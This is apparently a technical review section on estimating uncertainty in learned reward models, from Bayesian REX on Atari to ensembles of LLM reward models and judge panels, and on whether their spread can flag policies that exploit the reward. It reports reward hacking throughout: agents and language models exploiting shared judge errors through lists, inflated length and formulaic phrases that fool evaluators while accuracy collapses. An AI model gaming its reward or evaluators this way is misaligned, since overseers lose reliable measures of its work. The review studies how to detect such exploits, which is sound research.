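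Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, alternated between collecting labels and training. Their agent played for a while, an annotator compared pairs of roughly 1.7-second clips from its recent play, and the reward network trained on all the comparisons so far. Then the agent resumed training on the updated reward. If it began to exploit the reward, clips of the exploit could reach the annotator. In most experiments the annotator was a program with access to the game score.

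The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 6,300 of them collected while the agent trained. The method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but Ibarz and colleagues report some reward hacking, and in Private Eye the preferences seriously hurt performance unless the demonstrations also supplied labels. The Bayesian REX experiments added only one or two labels, but nobody trained an agent afterwards to test whether they were enough.

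### Choosing what to label

Brown and colleagues added three labels, but the flagging rule would have prompted only one of them, the label on the MAP policy in Breakout. They already knew that the no-op policy was bad. Labelling the policies with the highest posterior mean return would have produced all three labels. With half a dozen policies in each game, a person could also have watched them all.

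When there are thousands of candidates and few labels, it matters which candidates get labeled. The usual approach is to label the cases where the plausible rewards disagree most. Like the exploit check, this assumes that disagreement is greatest where the learned reward is wrong.

Early evidence from Atari was mixed. Christiano and colleagues introduced the approach for deep networks in 2017, training several reward networks and requesting labels for the clips on which they disagreed. This method used labels more efficiently in about three-quarters of their simulated-robot and Atari tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that the same selection rule did no better than choosing clips at random and slowed training of the reward network, so they chose clips at random.

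Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the assumption directly using human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They started each reward model from the same pre-trained language model, gave it a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained it on its own random half of the data. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the models' disagreement about which summary a person would prefer.

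The selection procedure drew 16 comparisons at random, obtained the label of the most informative one, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison on which the models disagreed most. Another picked a model at random and followed its predictions, and a third chose the comparison for which a single model's prediction was least certain. Over five training runs, none of the three was significantly more accurate than choosing at random.

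To find out why, they trained one model on the full data set, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew labels from them to train a new ensemble on part of the data. They could then compare the ensemble's disagreement about each pair of summaries with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error, so the ensemble's members agreed on many of the pairs it got badly wrong.

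Gleave and Irving suspect that models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model are too similar to disagree usefully. They acknowledge that they tested only summarization, where random choice may be hard to beat, and that generating new pairs to compare might have helped more than choosing among existing ones. The correlation was still rising at 42 models, and they speculate that thousands might be enough. Bayesian REX draws thousands of rewards, but they all use the same 64 features. Gleave and Irving's result also concerns ordinary summaries, so it doesn't rule out a stronger correlation for exploits, which may be much further from the training data.

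More recent work on language models found a gain from selecting which responses to compare. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, put a probability distribution over only the last layer of a small reward model, about 512 weights, much as Bayesian REX does. They approximated the posterior by a normal distribution centered on the best-fit weights. The language model generated several responses to each prompt, and the method drew a reward function from the posterior, took the highest-scoring response, and chose a rival to compare with it. A parameter α set the balance between strong rivals (α = 1) and rivals for which the outcome was most uncertain (α = 0).

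| Method | Accuracy with 1,400 labels | Accuracy with 3,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| α = 0, most uncertain rival | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| α = 1, strong rival | 0.593 | 0.635 |

The accuracies are for comparisons the model had not seen, where guessing would give 0.5. The first column averages three runs and the second comes from one. Every setting beat random pairs, but with more labels the best results came from ignoring the uncertainty about the rival. The gain may therefore come largely from comparing good responses with each other. That would fit the Atari cases, where the policies with the highest predicted returns most needed a label. A second reward model supplied the labels in place of a human annotator. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy to the point where it might exploit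 the reward.

Selection works best where the learner can compute the posterior well. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies small grid worlds in which the learner knows everything except the reward. The learner picks a square and asks an expert to demonstrate from there, instead of asking for a comparison.

They showed that choosing demonstrations by one measure of uncertainty can stop learning altogether. Under an earlier rule, the learner requests a demonstration where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. Their example includes a "jail" square that the agent can't leave, where all actions are equally good and the expert picks among them at random. The expert's action there stays unpredictable however many demonstrations the learner sees, so the learner keeps requesting demonstrations from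 the jail forever. With either of two other rules, which estimate how much a demonstration would teach the learner, it found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 random versions of the problem.

Their main method queries the square where a demonstration would reveal most about whether the learner's current policy is making a mistake, giving more weight to squares the policy visits often. On 10×10 grids with two possible starting squares, the learner's policy matched the best possible one by the 50th query, averaged over 16 grids. The competing methods were still behind, including the rule from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which queries the square where the policy's loss has the highest value at risk. Without the weighting by visits, the main method did no better than that rule. On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the value-at-risk rule roughly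 matched the main method.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries needed to reach a reliable policy, but it is extremely loose. For 100 squares, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the tolerances used in the 10×10 experiment, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion queries, while 50 were enough in practice.

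## Ensembles, dropout and variational posteriors

Sampling from the reward posterior is practical when only a few parameters vary, as in a small grid world or the last layer of a frozen network. For larger problems, researchers use substitutes that require less computation. An *ensemble* is a group of networks that start training from different random weights. *Dropout* uses a single network and switches off a random part of it each time it computes a return. *Variational inference* picks a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and finds the member closest to the posterior. Each method produces a spread of predicted returns, which can be used to compute a mean and a 0.05-VaR and apply the flagging rule. The meaning of a flag depends on the source of that spread.

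### Five networks with different seeds

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues repeated their Atari evaluation with an ensemble of five T-REX networks. The networks differed in their starting weights and in the training clips sampled from the twelve recordings. Each network learned its own features, so disagreement between the networks can reflect uncertainty about the features, which the sampler does not capture.

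Training only moves each network in the ensemble towards a good fit, whereas the sampler also visits rewards that fit somewhat less well. The ensemble's spread therefore shows how much the learned reward depends on the random initialization and the choice of clips. If training always ends at the same kind of reward, the networks will agree even when other kinds fit the preferences equally well.

Brown and colleagues ran 100 episodes of each policy through all five networks. They subtracted each network's average return for policy A from all its predictions because the networks have no common scale. Policy A therefore averages zero under every network, so its 0.05-VaR of −119.5 in Beam Rider can only come from variation between episodes. The sampler's bound averages out that variation before taking the percentile, while the ensemble's bound mixes it with uncertainty about the reward.

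The table gives each policy's mean followed by its 0.05-VaR. As before, the mean and MAP policies all beat the best recording.

| Game | A | D | Mean policy | MAP policy | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0.0 / −119.5 | 282.0 / −304.0 | 956.9 / −2,294.8 | 1,095.7 / −2,743.4 | −1,000.0 / −5,643.7 |
| Breakout | 0.0 / −506.3 | −57.9 / −2,140.0 | −5,389.5 / −867.4 | −3,168.5 / −1,066.5 | −39,338.4 / −95,987.2 |
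| Enduro | 0.0 / −137.7 | 1,081.1 / 270.3 | 3,408.9 / 908.0 | 23.2 / −1,854.1 | −1,618.1 / −3,875.9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0 / −320.9 | −386.3 / −837.3 | −1,013.1 / −2,621.8 | −636.8 / −1,820.1 | −19,817.9 / −28,209.7 |
| Space Invaders | 0.0 / −136.8 | 443.3 / 9.0 | 1,105.6 / −392.4 | 989.0 / −387.2 | −211.9 / −311.9 |

The no-op policy has the lowest mean in every game, so nobody choosing by the mean would pick it. Its 0.05-VaR is also very low in every game, but this doesn't show that the check works, because the spread isn't needed to reject the policy.

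For the other policies, using the spread makes the results worse. In Beam Rider, policy D scores almost six times as high as policy A, but its bound is lower (−304.0 versus −119.5), so the better player looks riskier. The rule flags both learned agents in Beam Rider and both in Space Invaders, so four of the ten good agents are false alarms. In Space Invaders, the two best players have lower bounds than the no-op policy.

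Episode length seems to be the cause. In both of these games, ranking the seven policies by the gap between their mean and their 0.05-VaR gives exactly the order of their episode lengths. This may be because the preferences don't determine a constant in the reward. If the two clips in a training pair are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes no comparison, so each network can learn a different constant. Subtracting A's return cancels the constant only for as many steps as A plays, and it still adds to the return at every further step. The returns of long episodes would then vary widely because of arbitrary differences between the networks.

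The ensemble's means are also wrong in Breakout and Seaquest, since A, the weakest player, has the highest mean in both games. In Breakout, the mean policy and the MAP policy have means below their own 5th percentiles, which is possible only if a few returns are extremely low. For the mean policy, the lowest 5% would have to average about −91,000 or less. That is close to the 5th percentile for idling through 99,994 steps, but the mean policy's games last 13,762 steps on average. A mistake in the table is more likely. Swapping the two figures in each row would make them look ordinary, but nothing in the paper confirms a swap. Either way, the ensemble's means for these two policies, which score about 400, are far below its mean for one that scores 2.

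Brown and colleagues call the ensemble's Beam Rider bounds uninformative and its Breakout and Seaquest predictions sometimes meaningless, but they rate its results on Enduro and Space Invaders as good. The Enduro rating is mostly justified, since the best player has the highest mean and bound.

### Random masks on one network

For dropout, Brown and colleagues trained one network and ignored a random half of its last-layer weights on each training pair. They used the same *mask*, or choice of weights to ignore, for every frame of both trajectories, so each mask defines a complete reward function. After training, they drew 50 masks and computed the return of 100 episodes under each.

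A short calculation shows what this spread measures. Let mᵢ be 1 if a mask keeps weight i and 0 if it drops it, each with probability one half. For a policy with feature counts Φ, the return under a mask is Σ mᵢwᵢΦᵢ, and over all masks

mean = ½ Σ wᵢΦᵢ,

variance = ¼ Σ (wᵢΦᵢ)².

The dropout variance depends on the learned weights but not on how well the preferences determined them. The check is meant to catch policies that collect a great deal of a feature that never varied in the recordings. The posterior gives that feature a wide range of possible weights, so the return of such a policy varies widely. But if training happened to leave the weight near zero, the feature adds almost nothing to the dropout variance.

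The formula also implies that the 5th percentile rarely falls below zero. If k features contribute equally and with the same sign, the standard deviation is 1/√k of the mean, or one eighth of it for 64 features. The 5th percentile of a normal distribution turns negative only when the standard deviation exceeds about 61% of the mean, which requires one or two dominant features or large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel.

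More data would not necessarily narrow the spread either, since the masks drop half the weights no matter how many preferences there are. Brown and colleagues cite Osband, who in 2016 made this objection to treating dropout as Bayesian inference. They still found that dropout sometimes works in practice.

| Game | A | D | Mean policy | MAP policy | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 20.9 / −1.5 | 63.5 / 11.0 | 218.2 / −89.2 | 211.2 / −148.7 | 171.2 / −3,385.7 |
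| Breakout | 10.8 / 5.2 | 56.0 / 28.5 | 822.9 / 77.3 | 519.7 / 73.8 | 6,050.7 / 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | 541.7 / 398.0 | 663.3 / 422.3 | 2,473.0 / 1,701.7 | 1,097.3 / 799.5 | 1,084.1 / 849.8 |
| Seaquest | 98.9 / 49.5 | 279.6 / 214.2 | 375.6 / 272.8 | 426.3 / 319.8 | 16,211.1 / 10,478.5 |
| Space Invaders | 10.6 / 0.8 | 28.9 / 15.6 | 125.9 / 54.4 | 110.6 / 52.5 | 8.4 / −8.6 |

Dropout gives the no-op policy the lowest bound in Beam Rider and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders the no-op policy also has the lowest mean, so the spread matters only in Beam Rider. In Beam Rider the rule flags the no-op policy, but also both learned agents, which score over 5,000.

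In Breakout, Seaquest and Enduro, dropout ranks the no-op policy above policies A to D on both measures, so the rule fails to detect it. In Enduro, dropout gives the no-op policy twice A's return, and episode length can't explain the difference because both policies last 3,322 steps.

Brown and colleagues also trained agents on the rewards that these two methods learned. In Seaquest, the ensemble and dropout agents both scored zero in all thirty test episodes. Dropout's predicted return for the no-op policy is 58 times its predicted return for policy D, which may explain the dropout agent's score. These agents could have tested the check better than the no-op policy did, because they were trained to maximize the learned rewards being checked, but the paper doesn't give their predicted returns.

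### Distributions fitted to the posterior

The variational methods for inverse reinforcement learning discussed here learn from a good player's demonstrations, not from rankings, and use the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. The slow part is still getting the action values Q(s, a) from a reward, but the reverse calculation takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state),

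where the value of a state is the highest Q of any action there.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that proposes action values and derives the rewards from them. On a 12×12 grid, it took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, compared with 246 seconds for Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler. That makes it a useful standard for judging faster approximations.

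They compared it with AVRIL, a variational method from Chan and van der Schaar (2021). AVRIL has one network that outputs a mean and a variance for each reward and another that outputs a single estimate of each action value. Training penalises the two networks for departing from the equation above.

Using a single estimate of the action value makes the reward distribution too narrow. Suppose the demonstrations are consistent with any action value from 0 to 20, and the next state's discounted value is 5. The reward could then be anything from −5 to 15. If a method fixes the action value at 10, the only reward consistent with the equation is 5, and the method's reward distribution shrinks towards 5.

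In a 3×3 grid with a goal worth 10 in one corner and a dangerous square worth −30 next to it, ValueWalk's samples matched those of the original sampler, given 50 steps of demonstration. Some of AVRIL's distributions were much narrower, plotted on an axis about a quarter as wide, and made the true rewards of the goal and the dangerous square look extremely unlikely. AVRIL's posterior would contain hardly any reward functions that heavily penalised the dangerous square, so the 0.05-VaR would give little warning about a policy that crossed it.

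Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. Unlike ValueWalk, AVRIL was not given the transition dynamics, and it learned nothing about squares the demonstrator never visited. Giving AVRIL the dynamics fixed this. AVRIL's Gaussian posterior is a further limit, because the true posterior for the dangerous square was strongly skewed.

In a 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues kept the speed of variational inference but fitted a distribution to the action values. Their method, Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), also models how these values vary together, because a Boltzmann-rational player's choices depend only on the differences between them. Raising all the values in a state by the same amount leaves the demonstrations just as likely, so the demonstrations leave the values' overall level uncertain. QVIRL then derives the reward distribution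 from the Bellman equation, using an approximation for the highest of several uncertain values.

They tested QVIRL on 100 random 8×8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and used ValueWalk as the standard. For each method they also trained a mean policy, which maximises the average return over that method's posterior, and a cautious policy, which maximises the average return over the worst tenth of rewards in that posterior. The last two columns show how these policies did over the worst tenth of ValueWalk's rewards. A return of 0 matches random play and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward.

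| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Mean policy, worst tenth | Cautious policy, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −86.3 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's contain the true reward only 52.1% of the time. That figure is for the best value, found on separate grids, of a setting that controls how strongly the equation binds AVRIL's two networks. If the binding is too weak, the posterior stays near the prior, and if it is too strong, the posterior collapses towards a single reward.

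However, those intervals cover the reward in one square at a time, and the check needs the spread of a sum over many squares. The last two columns come closer to testing that. Using its posterior to choose a cautious policy hardly improved QVIRL's result, and that policy did worse than ValueWalk's cautious policy. A 0.05-VaR is computed from the tail of the posterior, and Bajgar and colleagues think these results show that QVIRL captures the tails less well than the mean.

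The same experiment shows that average return and worst-tenth return would both rank a worse policy above the optimal one even with a nearly exact posterior, so better approximation can't remove this limit. Under ValueWalk's posterior, the policy that is optimal for the true reward had an average return of 64.0 and a worst-tenth return of −4.1. ValueWalk's mean policy had 112.1 and 59.9, although its true return was only 75.4. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the optimal policy does not avoid the rest.

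QVIRL also learned two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, from the screen, with 20 expert demonstrations per game. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns no distribution. QVIRL gave much higher probability to the expert's actions in held-out games, although the paper computes that probability differently for QVIRL than for the other methods. Neither result shows whether the spread of a policy's return is right, and there is no exact posterior for Atari to compare it with.

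Away from the demonstrations, the width of QVIRL's posterior depends on choices that Bayes' theorem doesn't determine. In continuous or very large environments, the method fits the posterior only at the states it is given, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding other states, such as those from the current agent's own play. They also weight the prior with a tunable coefficient. An exploit usually visits states that no demonstrator reached, so the posterior's width there could depend heavily on whether the added states included similar ones.

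### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Ensembles are also a common way to estimate uncertainty in the reward models used to train language models. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ensemble's spread grows on unfamiliar data. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four human preference datasets. One estimate of uncertainty was the standard deviation across five separately trained models. Another came from a single model with several output heads, each giving its own variance.

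They then compared average uncertainty on ordinary chat and on five specialised data sets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Both ensemble-style methods gave nearly the same uncertainty on all six. Their own model, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, gave lower uncertainty on chat than on the other five.

The ensemble's similar spread on mathematics may have been reasonable, because it was about equally accurate on chat (96.1%) and reasoning (96.4%) in RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between better and worse answers. Its results on the benchmark's hard chat comparisons are more worrying. It was right only 50.2% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, and Sun and colleagues do not report its uncertainty there.

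Their own measure also isn't directly comparable, because it defines a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses. Two responses with the same mean and standard deviation overlap completely, however small that standard deviation is. A data set whose answers all receive similar scores would therefore look uncertain even if the model were sure of each score. This favors their model in tests on unfamiliar data if it scores that data within a narrow range.

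The ensemble result fits what Gleave and Irving found with summaries, where models that started from one pre-trained network disagreed too little to reveal their errors. It differs from the Atari result, where the ensemble's disagreement grew with episode length. The Atari networks started from different random weights, and their errors could add up over thousands of steps, whereas a language reward model gives one score per response.

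### Testing the substitute first

A flag's strength as evidence depends on whether the approximate posterior is too narrow or too wide. If it is too narrow, as AVRIL's is, a flag is stronger evidence of a problem, because the policy looks bad even within an unduly small range of rewards, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety. The Atari ensemble has the opposite fault in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, where surviving longer widens the spread, so a flag on a long-lived policy may reflect little more than how long it survived.

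Comparing the approximation with a full sampler on a small problem can reveal which way it errs, and Bajgar and colleagues recommend ValueWalk for this. But small grids lack the features learned from a screen and the 99,994-step episodes that caused much of the trouble on Atari.

Policies of known quality are available on any task and would have exposed some of the failures. The ensemble's 0.05-VaR puts A to D in reverse order in Breakout and ranks A above D in Beam Rider and Seaquest. These errors are enough to reject its bounds in those games before looking at any suspect policy. However, dropout's 0.05-VaR puts A to D in the right order in all five games and still misses the no-op policy in three of them. A set of reference policies therefore needs at least one known exploit, preferably one that an agent found by training on the same reward.

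Running two methods side by side would also help. In Seaquest, the sampler and dropout both gave the no-op policy an excellent bound, while the ensemble gave it a terrible one. That disagreement would have been a reason to watch the policy, but it would not have shown that the policy was bad, because methods can also disagree about a good policy. In Breakout, the MAP policy plays well, but the sampler's bound for it is below A's and dropout's is above D's.

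## Errors that every sampled reward shares

A *shared error* is a mistake that every sampled reward contains. It shifts all of a policy's predicted returns by the same amount, so it doesn't change their spread. Posterior spread measures how far the sampled rewards are from each other, not from the true reward. Comparing two methods reveals a mistake only if one of them avoids it, and in Seaquest the posterior sampler and dropout both overrated the no-op policy.

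### One embedding for every sample

Bayesian REX samples 64 reward weights but keeps fixed the network that turns a screen into 64 features. Suppose a policy's true return is w*ᵀΦ + G, where Φ is its feature counts, w* is the correct weights for them, and G is the value of everything in its play that the features don't capture. Each sampled reward predicts a return of wᵀΦ, which leaves out G. The variance of these predictions is ΦᵀΣΦ, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights, so it is the same however large G is.

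If the network in the two-feature game had learned a feature for time alive but none for points, the three balanced demonstrations would have counts of 1, 2 and 3. A single weight of length 1 can only be +1 or −1, and only +1 ranks the demonstrations correctly, so the posterior would contain one reward. That reward is wrong because it ignores points, but the posterior would show no uncertainty about it. The idle policy that survives for 1,000 units of time would have a mean and a 0.05-VaR of 1,000 and a standard deviation of zero. With both features, its 0.05-VaR was −588 and the rule flagged it.

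A feature can also be present but unreliable. One that tracks broken bricks in the recordings might respond to something else on a screen that no recording reached. The sampled rewards would assign different values to a broken brick, but they would all use the same wrong count.

The bounds in Brown and colleagues' work depend on good features, a well-explored posterior and accurate preferences. If any of these conditions fails, the samples can share an error. A sampler stuck in one region returns similar rewards, which therefore agree. Labeling errors can also affect every sample, because all the samples are conditioned on the same 66 preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula tolerates occasional mistakes, but an annotator who consistently prefers showy play to effective play would shift the whole posterior. Researchers can check the sampler by restarting it from other points and comparing the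 results, but the samples can't be used to test the features or labels this way. Brown and colleagues leave to future work how to detect when a relevant feature is missing.

### Splitting an error into shared and private parts

Research on language models offers a cleaner way to analyse the problem, because a reward model gives one score per response instead of a sum over thousands of steps. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study a panel of J *judges*, which are reward models or language models that score responses. In the simplest version of their model, judge j's score is the response's true quality q plus an error c + u_j. The part c is the same for every judge, and u_j belongs to judge j alone. Both average zero over responses, all the parts are independent, and the private parts have equal variance. Then

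error variance of the panel's average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's average.

Averaging the judges' scores partly cancels their private errors but leaves the shared error c unchanged, because c is the same for every judge. Subtracting the panel's average from one judge's score removes both q and c, so disagreement among the judges depends only on their private errors. The table compares two panels of five judges.

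| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Only private errors | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The panel with mostly shared errors disagrees a tenth as much as the other panel but has five times the error variance. Adding judges widens the gap, and with 100 judges in each panel the error variances would be 1.001 and 0.01, respectively.

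A reward posterior can estimate its own error if all its assumptions hold. The true reward is then like one more draw from the posterior, so c, the difference between its return and the posterior mean, has the same variance as u, the difference between a sampled reward's return and that mean. The spread of the samples therefore gives the correct typical size of the shared error, even though that error adds nothing to the spread. A missing feature breaks this equality because it adds to c without changing u.

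### Why scores can't reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can recover c from the scores alone. Take any function h of the response that averages zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. Each score is unchanged, because

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j.

Suppose all five judges give one essay 8 and another 6. The essays may deserve those scores, or they may deserve 6 and 8, with every judge overrating the first by 2 and underrating the second by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them, including the variance and the 5th percentile, is also the same. Adding a hundred judges who give the same scores would not show which case is true.

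Under the proposition, estimating the shared error requires either a measure of quality from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors are structured. Bayesian REX relies on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of its 64 features and that the prior and likelihood are right. The equality between shared and private variance follows from that assumption, so the samples can't be used to confirm the equality.

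Disagreement can still be useful even though it doesn't measure c. If unfamiliar behaviour tends to make both parts of the error larger, a policy with a large shared error will often have a wide spread too. The exploit check depends on how often this tendency holds.

### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much reward models must differ for their disagreement to be useful in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task. They repeated this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing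 news summaries that are faithful to the article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pre-training scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the assistant task.

For the largest models, the researchers drew 64 summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one that a single reward model scored highest. That model gave the selected summaries an average reward of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy gave them 2.63, and models from other copies gave them 2.35. The first model therefore overstated the reward by 0.25 relative to models with the same pre-training, and by 0.53 relative to models with different pre-training. About half of the larger gap was an error that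 models with the same pre-training shared. Models from other copies may share further errors with the first model, which this comparison can't detect.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time. The table shows how often the chosen Reddit summary beat one from the original language model, again with 64 candidates and the largest reward models.

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
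|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pre-training | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pre-training | 90.0% |

A larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, which had not seen that data. PaLM 2's ratings also showed that ensembles helped. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, however, its ratings showed more cases than the T5 model's in which further training made the responses worse.

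They also looked for exploits that ensembles of models with different pre-training failed to prevent, and they found several:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, against about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the post doubled too.
- News summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and left out numbers.

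The individual members showed the same tendencies, although in the list example only three of the five reached the ensemble's level. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to lengths far beyond any in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but that far from the training data their members can agree and be wrong. The slow demonstrators in the two-feature game caused the same kind of failure.

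Some of these changes are worse than others. A short summary with no numbers is less likely to contain a false number, so the faithfulness models may have accurately measured a goal that was too narrow. The researchers relied on automatic judges, so the paper does not show how much people would have disliked the lists.

### Four evaluators and a rising reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a shared error develop over a long training run. They trained the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a data set of school mathematics problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model gave to "Yes" after reading the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?"

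Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with the model evaluating its own work. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic and contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

They repeated the run with the average reward of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before, and the model found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly. This is more striking because the reward averages logarithms, so a single low probability lowers it sharply. An evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 1% contributes −4.6 before averaging, whereas the highest possible contribution is zero. The average is therefore hard to keep raising unless nearly all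 the evaluators give "Yes" a high probability.

The paper shows that four models from four developers can share a weakness that training will exploit. It doesn't report how much the evaluators disagreed during the collapse, so it can't show exactly what a check on the spread would have detected.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Shared errors are also common when nobody is optimizing against the judges. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

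effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As the number of judges n grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is their average correlation, and never exceeds it. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Just over half of these unanimous mistakes were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", although that label was correct for only 16.5% of the items.

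*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges gave between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on three similar tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge, but a correlation of 0.34 still limits a panel of any size to about three effective votes.

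### Optimization searches for what is left

Averaging sampled rewards removes errors specific to individual samples, so an agent trained on the average can exploit only the errors that remain. With thousands of samples, as in Bayesian REX, almost all the remaining errors are shared by every sample.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much a search can gain from them. Suppose a language model writes K responses and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the average's error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the panel overstates the quality of its choice by at most

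√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, the largest error among the K responses approaches this value as K grows. With 32 responses, the limit is 2.66 for the five judges with mostly shared errors and 1.18 for the five with only private errors. With 100 judges in each panel, the limits are 2.63 and 0.26. More judges protect against the search only if their errors are private.

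The limit grows slowly with K, but Afrin and Shihab's guarantee does not cover training, which changes the distribution that the responses come from. They warn that training may move this distribution towards regions where the judges' calibration fails.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning against one reward model continued, the reward models agreed less about the responses, especially if their pre-training differed. Training on one model exploits errors that the others don't share. This suggests that the exploit check should work better on a policy trained on a single reward than on one trained on the average. The Atari results are too few to test this, but they include one example. In the 2019 version of Bayesian REX, the Beam Rider agent trained on the average reward played worse than the best recording, but its 0.05-VaR was more than six times that of policy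 D, the best of the four reference policies.

### Tests with an outside measure

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of real reward models. They used five models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of them. Of these 44 problems, the answer with the highest average score across the five reward models was correct for 12 and wrong for 32.

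The reward model that performed best on separate data picked a correct answer for 9 problems, and a rule that penalized disagreement did so for 13. The differences between the rules are too small to show which is best. Across all possible panels, five models did better than single models by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging also made the chosen answer's score less inflated, but most of the mistakes remained.

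In another experiment, the researchers measured errors against a Llama-based reward model that was not in any panel. Four judges from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. When four judges replaced one, the overstatement fell by 33% for one answer-writing model and 46% for another, but the loss of quality from choosing the wrong answer fell by only 10% and 16%. These figures lack a problem-by-problem comparison, so they are only descriptive.

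Errors in the Llama model's scores distort this measurement. If it scores a response too low, every judge in the panel appears to overrate that response by the same amount. Noise in the Llama model's scores therefore looks exactly like shared error and leaves the disagreement among the judges unchanged. If the Llama model makes the same mistakes as the panel, those mistakes cancel out in the comparison, and the measured shared error is too small.

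Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors, η₁ and η₂, are independent of each other and of the panel's error e. The panel's apparent errors are then e − η₁ and e − η₂. Their product averages Var(e), since the terms containing η₁ or η₂ average zero. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave estimates as high as 1.626, while two measures gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623.

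The method was not useful on real data. For GSM8K, the two measures were whether the answer was correct and the Llama reward model. The estimated error variance had a median of only 0.017 over 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of answers, but with only 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. As a result, every limit was at the maximum of the scale and ruled nothing out. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful result would need about 100,000 pairs.

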